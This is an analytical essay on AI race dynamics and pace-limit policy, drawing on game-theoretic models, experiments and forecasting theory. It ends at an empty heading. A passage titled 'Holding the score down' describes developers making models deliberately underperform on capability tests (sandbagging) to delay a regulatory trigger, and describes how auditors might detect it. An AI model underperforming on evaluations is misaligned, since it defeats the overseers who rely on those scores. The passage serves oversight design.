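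| What makes developers hurry | Hurdle, per cent a month | Research share, per cent | Months to arrival | Probability of catastrophe, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, the contest for the prize, and ignoring the danger to rivals | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Discounting and the contest | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| Discounting, and ignoring the danger to rivals | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Discounting alone (the common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

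The common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and leaves out their customers and everyone else, so 69 months is not an estimate of how long society should want to wait. If the rule could delay arrival by at most twelve months, the best common share would be 7.7 per cent and the probability of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan finds that the contest explains most of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and the common rule, but its share depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Abolishing the contest first would cut the probability from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the whole reduction. If a policy first made each developer take into account all the danger its research causes, the probability would fall to 33 per cent, and abolishing the contest afterwards would supply only 39 per cent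 of the whole reduction.

The answers differ because the causes multiply each other. A developer that bears a third of the danger it adds gives triple weight to every private reason for hurrying, the largest of which is the prize. Gan averages the results from the two orders and gets 65 per cent. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the average is 44 per cent. For a regulator who can change only one thing, the table is more useful than any of these percentages, since either change alone removes more than half of the danger.

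Liability is one way to make developers take account of the danger they pose to others, but it is a weak threat if the worst outcome would leave no working courts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) responds that smaller disasters come from the same failures as the worst ones, so a developer that fears paying for smaller disasters has a reason to avoid both. The paper also warns that verification of AI research would slow the race during development but make its final stage less stable.

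Gan assumed that racing developers put 50 per cent of their computing power into research. He did not measure the strength of the contest, but adjusted it until the model produced that share. At 50 per cent, a month of delay is worth 8.3 per cent. Discounting and ignored danger account for 0.75 of that, and the contest accounts for the rest because he fitted it that way. Developers would put 8 per cent into research and arrive in about 29 months if the contest were half as decisive, or put in 95 per cent and arrive in under 15 months if it were twice as decisive.

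No contest fits this calibration if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent. A month of delay is then worth less than 0.75 per cent, and developers would exceed a 50 per cent share even with no prize. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers, 5 to 10 per cent, fall in this range. Someone who accepts them can't use this calibration to blame the contest for the speed of development.

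### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan also holds one developer at a low research share and works out how the other two respond. All figures are percentages.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one developer restrained | Catastrophe, all three restrained | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 35 | 57 | 6 | 27 |
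| 5 | 44 | 65 | 40 | 28 |
| 10 | 46 | 68 | 52 | 30 |

In the top row, the rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent. Under Gan's arrival formula, they reach the dangerous capability in about 20 months instead of 18, so a developer that almost stops its research delays it by only two months. In the three-plan example, which uses separate, invented numbers, a pace limit needed to cause a nine-month delay to have a lower worst-case regret than faster defences.

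The probability of catastrophe still falls by 18 points. Most of that fall does not depend on how the rivals react. If they had carried on at 50 per cent, the probability would have fallen to about 61 per cent, because Gan assumes that each developer's models contribute a third of the danger and one developer has nearly stopped adding its third. If most of the danger came from whichever developer reached dangerous capabilities first, one developer's restraint would achieve much less.

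With Gan's payoffs, rivals slow down, but with some other payoffs they would speed up. When one developer slows, each of the others becomes more likely to win. This often means a rival gains more from pushing further, but it also has a bigger stake to lose in a catastrophe, and the same push increases that stake by a smaller fraction. If one of three otherwise equal developers slows slightly, these effects cancel exactly when the prize is three times $B$, the value Gan chose. With a smaller prize, the rivals would speed up slightly. With five developers, rivals would slow only if the prize exceeded fifteen times $B$.

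Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, says a firm that convincingly commits to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A rival that expects the firm to abandon the commitment has no reason to slow down.

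### Safety gains that developers spend on speed

Rivals also respond when safety research improves. In Gan's calibration, if safety research became a quarter more productive and developers kept their research share at 50 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But a month of delay is worth less when there is less hazard left to remove, so each developer raises its research share to 61 per cent. The probability then falls only to 66 per cent, and the dangerous capability arrives about a month sooner. For productivity increases of up to double, this response cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction that a fixed research share would have brought.

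This resembles the levee effect, in which people build on land that a new wall has made safer. Here the added risk offsets only part of the gain, so better safety research still helps. If officials made every developer spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, developers would put the rest into research, and the probability of catastrophe would still fall to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects voluntary safety audits, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, to lower the danger without slowing the race.

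Less productive safety research also speeds up the race. When productivity is three quarters of the fitted value, delay adds so little safety that developers race at the maximum share of 95 per cent. Planners who treat this productivity as uncertain therefore can't hold the arrival date fixed while they vary productivity.

### The number of competitors

In Gan's model, developers race harder as their number grows. Two developers use 11 per cent of their computing power for research and arrive in about 28 months, with a 53 per cent probability of catastrophe. Three arrive in 18 months. Four or five arrive in under 15 months, with an 81 per cent probability of catastrophe. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds its own fixed hazard, developers may slow down once there are more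 than three, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that fragmentation makes the race more dangerous, because firms that share a fixed pool of resources put more of it into speed. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for each firm. Firms race anyway, because staying out would give up the chance of winning without protecting them from a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the same situation the "suicide region".

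The effect of limiting resources on risk also reverses at this number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but with few firms it also lowers the chance that AGI ends in disaster, because firms spend some of the extra on safety. A cap on computing power in an industry with two or three developers could therefore delay a dangerous capability but make it more dangerous when it arrived. An analyst using robust decision making would rank the cap too highly if they scored it only by arrival date.

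### When a pause is in a state's own interest

People who argue that limits on the pace of AI development are hopeless usually treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, dispute this for superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant work. In their model, two states each choose either to race or to pause and make the technology safe. Racing and winning carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose $C$.

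One model calculates how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the benefit of a safe win, for a state to pause when its rival pauses and when its rival races. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with low uncertainty about the outcome, both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does. In between, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races if it doesn't.

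| Conditions, for equally capable states | A state pauses if its rival pauses | A state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | $C$ above 1.6 | $C$ above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, uncertainty doubled | $C$ above 0.8 | $C$ above 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage cut to 0.7, low uncertainty | $C$ above 0.8 | $C$ above 5.9 |

Many people would say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. On that view, neither state needs a treaty, and the obstacle is that governments don't see the danger that way. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly do, citing expert statements, polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and that year's American executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and polls of public concern don't show how a government weighs that concern against losing to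 a rival.

The assumptions also favour a pause because, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk. Pausing therefore sacrifices nothing and always works. In the previous section's terms, it's as if safety research were certain to succeed. The same 15 per cent figure also sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a racer gains.

Unequal states can respond differently to the same danger. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. The formulas imply that the leader pauses and the laggard races when a catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, so the leader's caution makes racing worthwhile for the laggard. A planner in the leading country who assumed that the rival had the same incentives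 would miss this.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states overestimate what they would gain by winning and that a state which races makes its opponents more likely to race. The second claim matters for the choice of baseline because, if it is right, a government that rejects a pace limit in favour of racing also moves the arrival date by speeding up its rivals. Dung also co-authored the moratorium model, so the two papers are not independent.

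### Sharing findings, punishment and rewards

Gan describes a case where developers slow down without any rule on speed. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models, so each would bear all the danger that its research added. Developers would then choose the same pace as the common rule, 69 months.

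Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and rivals abroad can read whatever they publish. The hazard he considers is also loss of control rather than misuse, and published findings could help people misuse AI. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that partial sharing carries a further danger. If developers shared what they already knew and then worked in secret, their capabilities would be nearly equal, and in the model developers cut the most corners when they are closely matched and have private ways to gain an edge.

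Governments could punish unsafe developers or reward careful ones. Han, Pereira and colleagues compared these options in a 2021 paper using an evolutionary game theory model, in which players copy strategies that are doing well. They found that punishment could slow unsafe developers but could also lead to over-regulation and reduce innovation. In several of their scenarios, rewarding developers who followed safety measures avoided this problem and sped up safe development. Such rewards would make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, so a planner who expects delay to be useful would have to weigh the lost time against the added care.

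### What war games add

Games with human players can reveal reactions that formal models leave out, such as mistrust and misreading. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from 43 games, run over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about possible AI futures. The facilitators reported recurring patterns in which races were destabilising, international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risk, and players struggled to align the interests of companies with those of nations.

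These patterns match the models, but facilitators' impressions can't show how often a rival would exploit a pause. The people who design and run a game also decide how much players gain by racing. To estimate a response function, researchers would have to run the same game many times, have the leader pause in a random half of the runs, and compare what the rivals did.

RAND's exercises are larger but address a different question. Girven, who describes their aim as preparedness rather than prediction, reports 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours in two-hour sessions, or about 13 players a session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the design. Participants receive a scenario that is both an acute national-security crisis and a signpost on the way to transformative AI, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads them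 through a response. The capability's arrival is part of the scenario, so players practise reacting to it but cannot change when it arrives.

### Testing whether each party would keep to a plan

Robust decision making usually assumes that whoever adopts a plan will carry it out. Neighbouring water utilities may share reservoirs and treatment works and sell one another water in droughts. They cannot assume that every partner will keep to a shared plan, because a plan that is robust for the region can be bad for one town. Gold, Reed and colleagues (2022) therefore tested regional plans for stability as well as robustness. They let individual utilities depart from a shared plan in their own interest while their partners kept to it, and looked at who gained and who lost.

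The same test can be applied to Gan's illustrative common rule with a twelve-month limit on delay. If all three developers keep to a 7.7 per cent research share, arrival takes 30 months, a delay of twelve months, and the probability of catastrophe is 47 per cent. The rule then passes an ordinary robustness test. If one developer secretly returns to 50 per cent, Gan's formulas put arrival at 18 months, which eliminates the delay, and that developer wins the prize 55 per cent of the time. Its expected payoff rises by about 6 per cent, each rival's falls by about a third, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 59 per cent.

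The cheat can gain slightly more, up to about 7 per cent, by choosing a lower share. If inspectors were certain to catch it, a penalty worth 7 per cent of its expected payoff would be enough to deter it. If they caught one cheat in four, the penalty would have to be about 28 per cent. In Roussel and colleagues' two-state model, however, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause when $C$ lies between the two thresholds, so proof that the other state is pausing matters more than penalties.

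An analyst can run this test in every future and then use scenario discovery on the results. A pace limit may fail to reduce the danger even if everyone complies, depending on the productivity of safety research and the kind of hazard. It may also fail because someone gains by leaving it, which depends on factors such as the size of the prize, the number of developers and the chance of detection. A single measure of robustness would hide which of these problems needs attention. Analysts should also record regret separately for each party, since a party with large regret is the most likely to leave.

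The water example is easier. Utilities can state their costs and measure one another's withdrawals, while developers and governments have reasons to hide their payoffs and their research. A utility that breaks an agreement usually has to deal with the same partners the next year, but a developer that reaches a dangerous capability first may not need partners afterwards. The set of utilities in a region also changes slowly, whereas limiting today's leading AI developers makes it more attractive for a newcomer to enter. The test therefore has to include a party that never agreed to the plan.

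## How a trigger changes behaviour before and after it fires

Developers can respond to the trigger for a pace limit before it fires, by rushing work through or making their models look weaker than they are. Once it fires, each developer has to judge whether its rivals have really slowed down.

### Rushing to beat the rule

Suppose a government announces that in six months compute floors will cut each developer's research share to 10 per cent. Under Gan's illustrative formula, dangerous capabilities would arrive after about 18 months at full speed, or about 28 if the floors began at once. With six months' notice, they would arrive after about 26 months if the developer kept its usual 50 per cent share until the floors began, and after about 25 if it raised its share to 95 per cent. The notice and the rush together would remove nearly a third of the delay that immediate floors would cause.

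The formula leaves out the stockpiling of data that the AI Futures Project warns about. A developer could also pay another company to generate data while its own computers served customers, or train on its customers' logs, and the group would ban both practices.

Climate economists call a similar rush the green paradox. An oil owner who expects a future tax or ban to make her oil less valuable has a reason to sell more of it now. That lowers today's price and raises today's consumption, so a policy meant to reduce emissions increases them at first. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn set out the argument in 2008. Osterle, in *Fossil Fuel Extraction and Climate Policy*, points out that Sinn's basic model requires a fixed stock of fuel and no backstop technology (a substitute that could replace the fuel). Van der Ploeg and Withagen (2015), in *Global Warming and the Green Paradox*, add that climate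 policies may leave more fuel in the ground permanently, which can offset the early rush.

Evidence for the green paradox is mixed. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, studied the Waxman-Markey bill, which the US Congress debated in 2009 and 2010 but never enacted. Oil futures prices fell when the bill's odds of passing rose on a prediction market. They estimate that passage would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2 to 4 per cent. But Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023) find that climate policies cut investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5 per cent between 2015 and 2019, whereas the green paradox predicts a rise. Both findings can be true, because a company can pump its existing wells faster while drilling fewer new ones. Schneider (2023) reviews the conflicting literature and concludes that the anticipation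 effect is too large to ignore, but that researchers tend to overestimate its impact on climate targets.

The rush could matter more for AI, because burning oil early leaves less to burn later, while research done early still counts after the limit begins. A temporary limit also only delays research, whereas a climate policy can keep some fuel in the ground for good. But investors who expect a limit may stop paying for new data centres well before it starts, as the oil companies cut their investment. That would delay a dangerous capability even if the limit never came into force. An analyst should therefore test some response functions in which an announcement speeds developers up and others in which it slows them down.

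### Holding the score down

A developer can also delay a trigger by keeping its models' scores low. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might tune their models to a regulator's measure of capability, or make them deliberately underperform on tests of AI research (sandbagging). If the score normally rises by one point a month, a developer that hides three points gains three months without the limit. The planner loses more than the three months, because the hidden models are the most capable ones and the lead time the planner allowed has already begun to run out.

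The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this. They could give the model a little extra training on AI research tasks and see whether its score jumps. They could also use AI systems to review the developer's research records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. Both checks need deep access to the company, and the second works only if the records are complete.

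A trigger can also fire too early. If a developer trains its models on the type of question in the test, their scores will rise without the models becoming more dangerous. A planner who sees only the scores can't tell this from a real increase in dangerous capabilities.

### What waiting is worth when a rival can move first

Adaptive pathways are attractive largely because waiting has value. London can put off choosing a new barrier until 2040 and learn more about the sea in the meantime. Economists call this benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

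Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, a paper that a journal published in 2002, works out what happens to this value when a rival can act first. A firm can pay $K$ to start a research project that might win a patent. The value of the patent, $\pi$, moves up and down at random, and a firm that has started researching succeeds at a constant rate $h$. With no competitor, the firm should start only when the patent's value reaches

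$$\pi_U = \frac{\beta_0}{\beta_0-1}\cdot\frac{r+h-\mu}{h}\,K,$$

where $r$ is the interest rate and $\mu$ is the expected growth of the patent's value. The last part of the formula, $K(r+h-\mu)/h$, is the value at which the project breaks even. The first fraction is always above 1 and grows with uncertainty, through $\beta_0$. If the interest rate is 5 per cent, the patent's value has no trend and it typically moves by 20 per cent a year, the fraction is about 1.9. The firm should then wait until the patent is worth nearly twice the break-even value.

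Suppose two firms want the same patent. If the first to invest were sure to win it, each would try to invest just before the other, and they would end up investing as soon as the project barely broke even, with no option value left. In Weeds's model, the first firm gains only a head start, because the second can still make the discovery first, so some of the option value survives.

For other parameter values, Weeds finds the opposite. Each firm knows that if it invests, its rival will soon follow, so both hold back and start later than a single firm would. She compares them to distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away and the sprint begins.

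Either outcome is possible for AI. A developer that waits for the results of safety research risks falling behind. In Gan's race model, a month's delay reduces a developer's payoff by 2.5 per cent because it is less likely to win, so waiting makes sense only if what it learns in that month adds more than that. A government that waits for clearer evidence before limiting development may find that rivals have built data centres in the meantime, which would make a later limit less effective. But if developers are holding back because none wants to start a sprint, a trigger that makes one of them speed up could lead them all to stop holding back. The firms in Weeds's model risk only their own money, so the model can't show how a shared danger would change either outcome.

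### When one firm stops and the other has to notice

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, add the risk of disaster. Two firms advance a technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. While the more advanced firm is still moving, a disaster can strike that permanently ends both firms' profits. Its hazard rate $\lambda$ never falls as the technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built and the danger is over, so all the hazard is step hazard in Gan's terms.

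Suppose both firms have reached level $t$, and one of them considers going a little further alone. It should stop if

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(t,t)}{\partial t_i} \le \lambda(t),$$

where $\pi(t_i,t_j)$ is its profit when it is at level $t_i$ and its rival is at $t_j$. The left side is the percentage by which its profit grows as it moves ahead of a rival that stands still. The right side is the chance of losing everything. The first level at which the condition holds is the ceiling.

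If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the ceiling. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and, left alone, will also prefer to stop. The floor is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the starting level. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading firm ends up between the floor and the ceiling in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by changing on its own. The firms can't stop together below the ceiling, because each would gain by continuing for a while after the other had stopped.

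Seeing each other clearly stops firms from racing past the ceiling, but the ceiling can still be dangerous. In one of the paper's illustrative examples, two firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with the technology. With one set of values, the floor is at 1.9 units of progress and the ceiling at 3.5. The paper's formulas then imply a 44 per cent chance of disaster by the floor and 78 per cent by the ceiling. If the firms split the prize evenly whatever they did, both would stop after one unit, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster.

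Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop takes time to arrive. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If news travels too slowly, each firm may do best to race forever as long as the other does. If it travels faster, the race ends, but each firm would prefer to stop second, so both hold out past the ceiling. As the delay gets shorter, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

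In a second illustrative example, a year of its own progress raises a firm's profit by 65 per cent, a year of its rival's progress cuts it by 22 per cent, the discount rate is 10 per cent a year, and each year of racing carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster. Endless racing can then be an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 years, on average, to detect a stop. The limit is this long because racing is so dangerous. A firm guarantees itself much less overshoot if detection is fast. The formulas put the average overshoot at no more than about five months if news of a stop takes a week to arrive, and fifteen days if it takes a day.

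These results depend on the danger ending when the firms stop. If a dangerous model stays dangerous for as long as it exists, the cost of going further is only the extra danger that each step adds. The condition for stopping becomes

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(t,t)}{\partial t_i} \le \frac{\lambda'(t)}{r+\lambda(t)},$$

where $\lambda'$ is the rate at which the hazard grows with the technology. In the first example, the right side can never exceed 0.4, while the left side is always 0.8, so there is no longer a ceiling. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level makes firms race further, because they have less left to lose. A regulator who expected fear of a dangerous model to stop the race would be wrong if state hazard made up most of the danger.

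The results also depend on the assumption that a firm can't restart after it stops, but most proposed pace limits are temporary. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can restart, the ceiling no longer applies. The threat of resuming could then support a race beyond the ceiling, or an agreement to stop well before it.

### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop if stopping made sense. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops, and they measure trust as the probability that the rival is not that type. They find three zones.

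When trust is low, no firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do, but neither will stop first. When trust is high, each firm is willing to stop first if it thinks the other probably won't, so two firms that are both willing to stop become less likely to race forever as trust rises.

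The speed of detection moves the boundaries between these zones. The results below are for the second example, if each firm gives its rival an 8 per cent chance of being willing to stop.

| Average time to detect a stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More than 28 months | The firms may stop together or race for ever |
| Between 7 and 28 months | Both always race for ever |
| Less than 7 months | A firm may stop first; with instant detection, two willing firms race for ever at most 30 per cent of the time |

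Faster detection does harm in the middle row because it reduces the expected loss from cheating on a joint stop. A firm that has agreed to stop can carry on until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Suppose that takes twelve months on average. If the rival does stop, the firm loses about 3.1 years' worth of current profit by carrying on, because this prolongs the danger for both. If the rival never stops, the firm gains about 0.44 years' worth by not falling behind. With an 8 per cent chance that the rival is willing to stop, the expected loss is 0.26 and the expected gain 0.40, so the firm carries on. Its rival reasons the same way, so neither stops. If confirmation took more than 28 months, the expected loss would exceed the expected gain and both would stop on the agreed date.

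This happens only over a narrow range of trust, about 7 to 12 per cent in the example. If racing carried a 45 per cent chance of disaster each year instead of 63, the range would be about 34 to 42 per cent, so firms that saw less danger would need more trust to stop together. Above the range, faster detection only helps. A planner therefore needs to know roughly how much rivals trust each other before treating a moderate improvement in monitoring as progress.

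### Thresholds in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments test whether people cooperate when they face a shared danger point. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents and ten more at €1 to contribute to the group. Every contributed chip paid each member 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

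When the students knew both the threshold and the loss, eight groups out of ten reached the threshold. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. In a third version the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and in a fourth both the threshold and the loss were uncertain. Across the last two versions, 16 groups out of 20 contributed so little that disaster was certain, and the other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of it. Students proposed higher targets when the threshold was uncertain than when it was known, but contributed about half as much.

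An expensive chip costs a player 95 cents after its 5-cent return. If the threshold is known and the group has contributed exactly enough to avoid disaster, holding back one chip costs the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere across a range of 100 chips, holding one back raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, an expected loss of only 15 cents. A self-interested player therefore keeps the chip, even if everyone else is contributing the full amount. In general, the cooperative outcome can hold only if the range is narrower than $15/0.95$, or about 15.8 chips.

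*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested that prediction with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98 per cent |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80 per cent |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55 per cent |
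| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46 per cent |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18 per cent |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups, which would mean the two papers are not fully independent. The change in behaviour between the second and third rows is still striking, because the threshold became only slightly less certain.

In adaptive planning, uncertainty is supposed to shrink as the danger approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in groups of six, who contributed money over ten rounds to avert a disaster. The threshold for averting it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range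 raised contributions and made disaster less likely, but not reliably.

Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a later experiment with 750 people, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. Halfway through, they told some groups that the threshold was about 50% higher than the groups had expected. These groups contributed much more in the second half, but they had contributed too little in the first half to be sure of making up the difference. Their total contributions were not statistically significantly higher than those of groups that had faced a wide range of possible thresholds around the higher value from the start. More hopefully, uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions when the threshold was easier to reach.

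A regulator can fix the test score at which a limit begins without knowing where the danger begins. In the experiments, fear of disaster kept players cooperating only when they knew almost exactly where the threshold was, and experts disagree about dangerous AI capabilities by far more than 10 per cent. The AI case is also harder because a developer could gain by crossing the threshold first, which no student in the experiments could. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding a penalty that does not depend on fear of the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A comparable penalty for AI might deny advanced chips to countries that refused a pace limit, though it would work only if the main suppliers joined.

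### Repairs

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. A reciprocal trigger would make that condition part of the rule. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States first set its limit on risk at a level it could achieve alone, then tighten it if China adopts similar rules and relax it if China speeds up.

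The three-plan example shows what the second half of that rule could be worth. Plan C, the pace limit, had a regret of 50 in a race. Suppose the government notices the race at once, pays 15 units for faster defences and has them ready in year 2. The capability still arrives in year 1, so the total loss is 40 and the regret falls to 25. If the government notices so late that the defences are ready only in year 3, the regret is 45. Reciprocity limits the damage much only if the government notices the race quickly, and even then plan B is safer, with a worst regret of 15. The rule can also cause the race it is meant to guard against, if a government mistakes a rival's new data centre for a sprint and relaxes its own limit.

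A promise to stop if the other side stops also doesn't settle who stops first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm will stop first only if trust is high, while a fixed common date for stopping can work at intermediate trust. Negotiators who distrust each other should therefore agree on a date before they discuss who stops first.

Quick verification helps with both problems, except in the narrow range of trust where it gives firms a reason to wait for proof. A fine for stopping late would remove that reason. In the example with twelve-month detection and 8 per cent trust, a fine of about seven weeks' current profit would be enough. A national regulator could fine competing companies, but no authority could fine two rival states, so they would need faster detection or more trust instead. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies should suffice for domestic rules. For international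 rules it wants hardware checks, such as devices that monitor traffic in data centres, because a state can hide more than a company can.

Private tests make a score harder to fake, and the AI Futures Project would include some benchmarks that developers have never seen. Regulators could also choose test dates at random, so that a developer couldn't hold back its strongest model until the inspectors had left. But they should be careful about keeping the trigger value secret. If a limit begins when the whole industry's progress passes some level, uncertainty about that level gives each developer the same reason to cheat as the students had. With a separate trigger for each company, a developer that goes too far sets off its own limit, so secrecy might make it more careful.

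Regulators can also base the trigger on computing power, which is hard to disguise. A large training run uses a lot of chips and electricity, which inspectors can measure without relying on the model's answers. But computing power becomes a worse guide to capability as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the trigger has to fall to a third of its value every year to catch the same capability. Developers would know that schedule in advance and have a reason to finish their largest runs before each cut. A regulator could reduce the rush by lowering the trigger a little every month instead of once a year, and could use surprise capability tests to check that the schedule still matched what the models could do.

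## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can change when a dangerous capability arrives, even if no rule depends on the forecast. When a respected forecaster predicts an early date, investors may pay for more data centres, which speeds up the capability's arrival, or governments may restrict developers, which delays it.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) named cases where people's reactions to a false belief make it come true. His example, according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), was an invented bank run in which depositors wrongly believe that a sound bank is failing, so they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Forecasts can also make themselves false. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

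The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people's reactions to forecasts made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Herbert Simon replied with a study of election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied with a study of prices, *The Predictability of Social Events*. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the debate from Morgenstern onward.

### When a public forecast can still be right

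Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private forecast, which only the forecaster sees, from a public one, which people react to. They and Simon showed that a public forecast can come true even though it changes events, because the forecaster can look for a number that will be correct once people react to it.

Suppose the wait for a dangerous capability will be between 0 and 20 years whatever anyone publishes, and let $R(p)$ be the actual wait if a forecaster publishes $p$. Then $R(0)$ is at least 0 and $R(20)$ is at most 20. If $R$ has no jumps, there must be some forecast $p^*$ from 0 to 20 for which $R(p^*) = p^*$. This forecast, called a fixed point, is correct when published.

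The simplest case is a straight line, in which the actual wait is a constant $a$ plus a slope $b$ times the published wait:

$$R(p) = a + bp, \qquad p^* = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

The numbers in these examples are invented. In the investor example, the constant is 2 and the slope is 0.5, so the actual wait is two years plus half the wait people expect. The slope is positive because a shorter published wait attracts money that speeds up development. People start out expecting ten years, so the capability would arrive in seven. The forecaster calculates this and publishes 7, which leads investors to spend more and cuts the wait to 5.5 years. When she publishes 5.5, the wait falls to 4.75. Her forecasts settle at 4 years, and a forecast of 4 years comes true.

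In the government example, the constant is 9 and the slope is −0.5, because a shorter published wait prompts restrictions that delay the capability. People initially expect a wait of 14 years and take no precautions, so the capability would arrive in 2. If the forecaster publishes 2, governments step in and the actual wait is 8 years, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. If she then publishes 8, governments relax and the wait falls to 5. Her forecasts alternate above and below 6 and eventually settle there.

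In both examples, each revision halves the distance to the correct forecast because the slope has a magnitude of 0.5. If the magnitude is greater than 1, repeated revision does not settle. With a constant of 15 and a slope of −1.5, the correct forecast is again 6, but a forecaster who starts at 5 and keeps revising sees waits of 7.5, 3.75, 9.4 and 0.9 years, and each miss is 50% larger than the last. With a constant of −2 and a slope of 1.5, the correct forecast is 4. A published forecast of 3 years leads to waits of 2.5 and then 1.75 years, while a published forecast of 5 years leads to waits of 5.5 and then 6.25 years. Each forecast changes investment in a way that moves the next forecast further from 4.

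A forecaster can stop the swings by moving only part of the way to each new estimate. With a slope of −1.5, a forecaster who moves halfway each time goes from 5 to 6.25 to 5.94, and soon reaches 6. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes a similar method in machine learning, where researchers retraining a model penalize large changes from the previous version. Partial revision doesn't help when the slope is above 1, because each step still moves the forecast in the wrong direction, only more slowly.

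A dangerous capability arrives only once, so a forecaster can't see the outcome of one forecast and then try another. She can revise her estimate as she sees investors and governments respond, but some of their responses are hard to reverse. If an early forecast leads companies to build data centres, a later, less alarming forecast won't remove them, and a straight-line relationship between forecast and outcome no longer describes what happens.

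### What the fixed-point argument assumes

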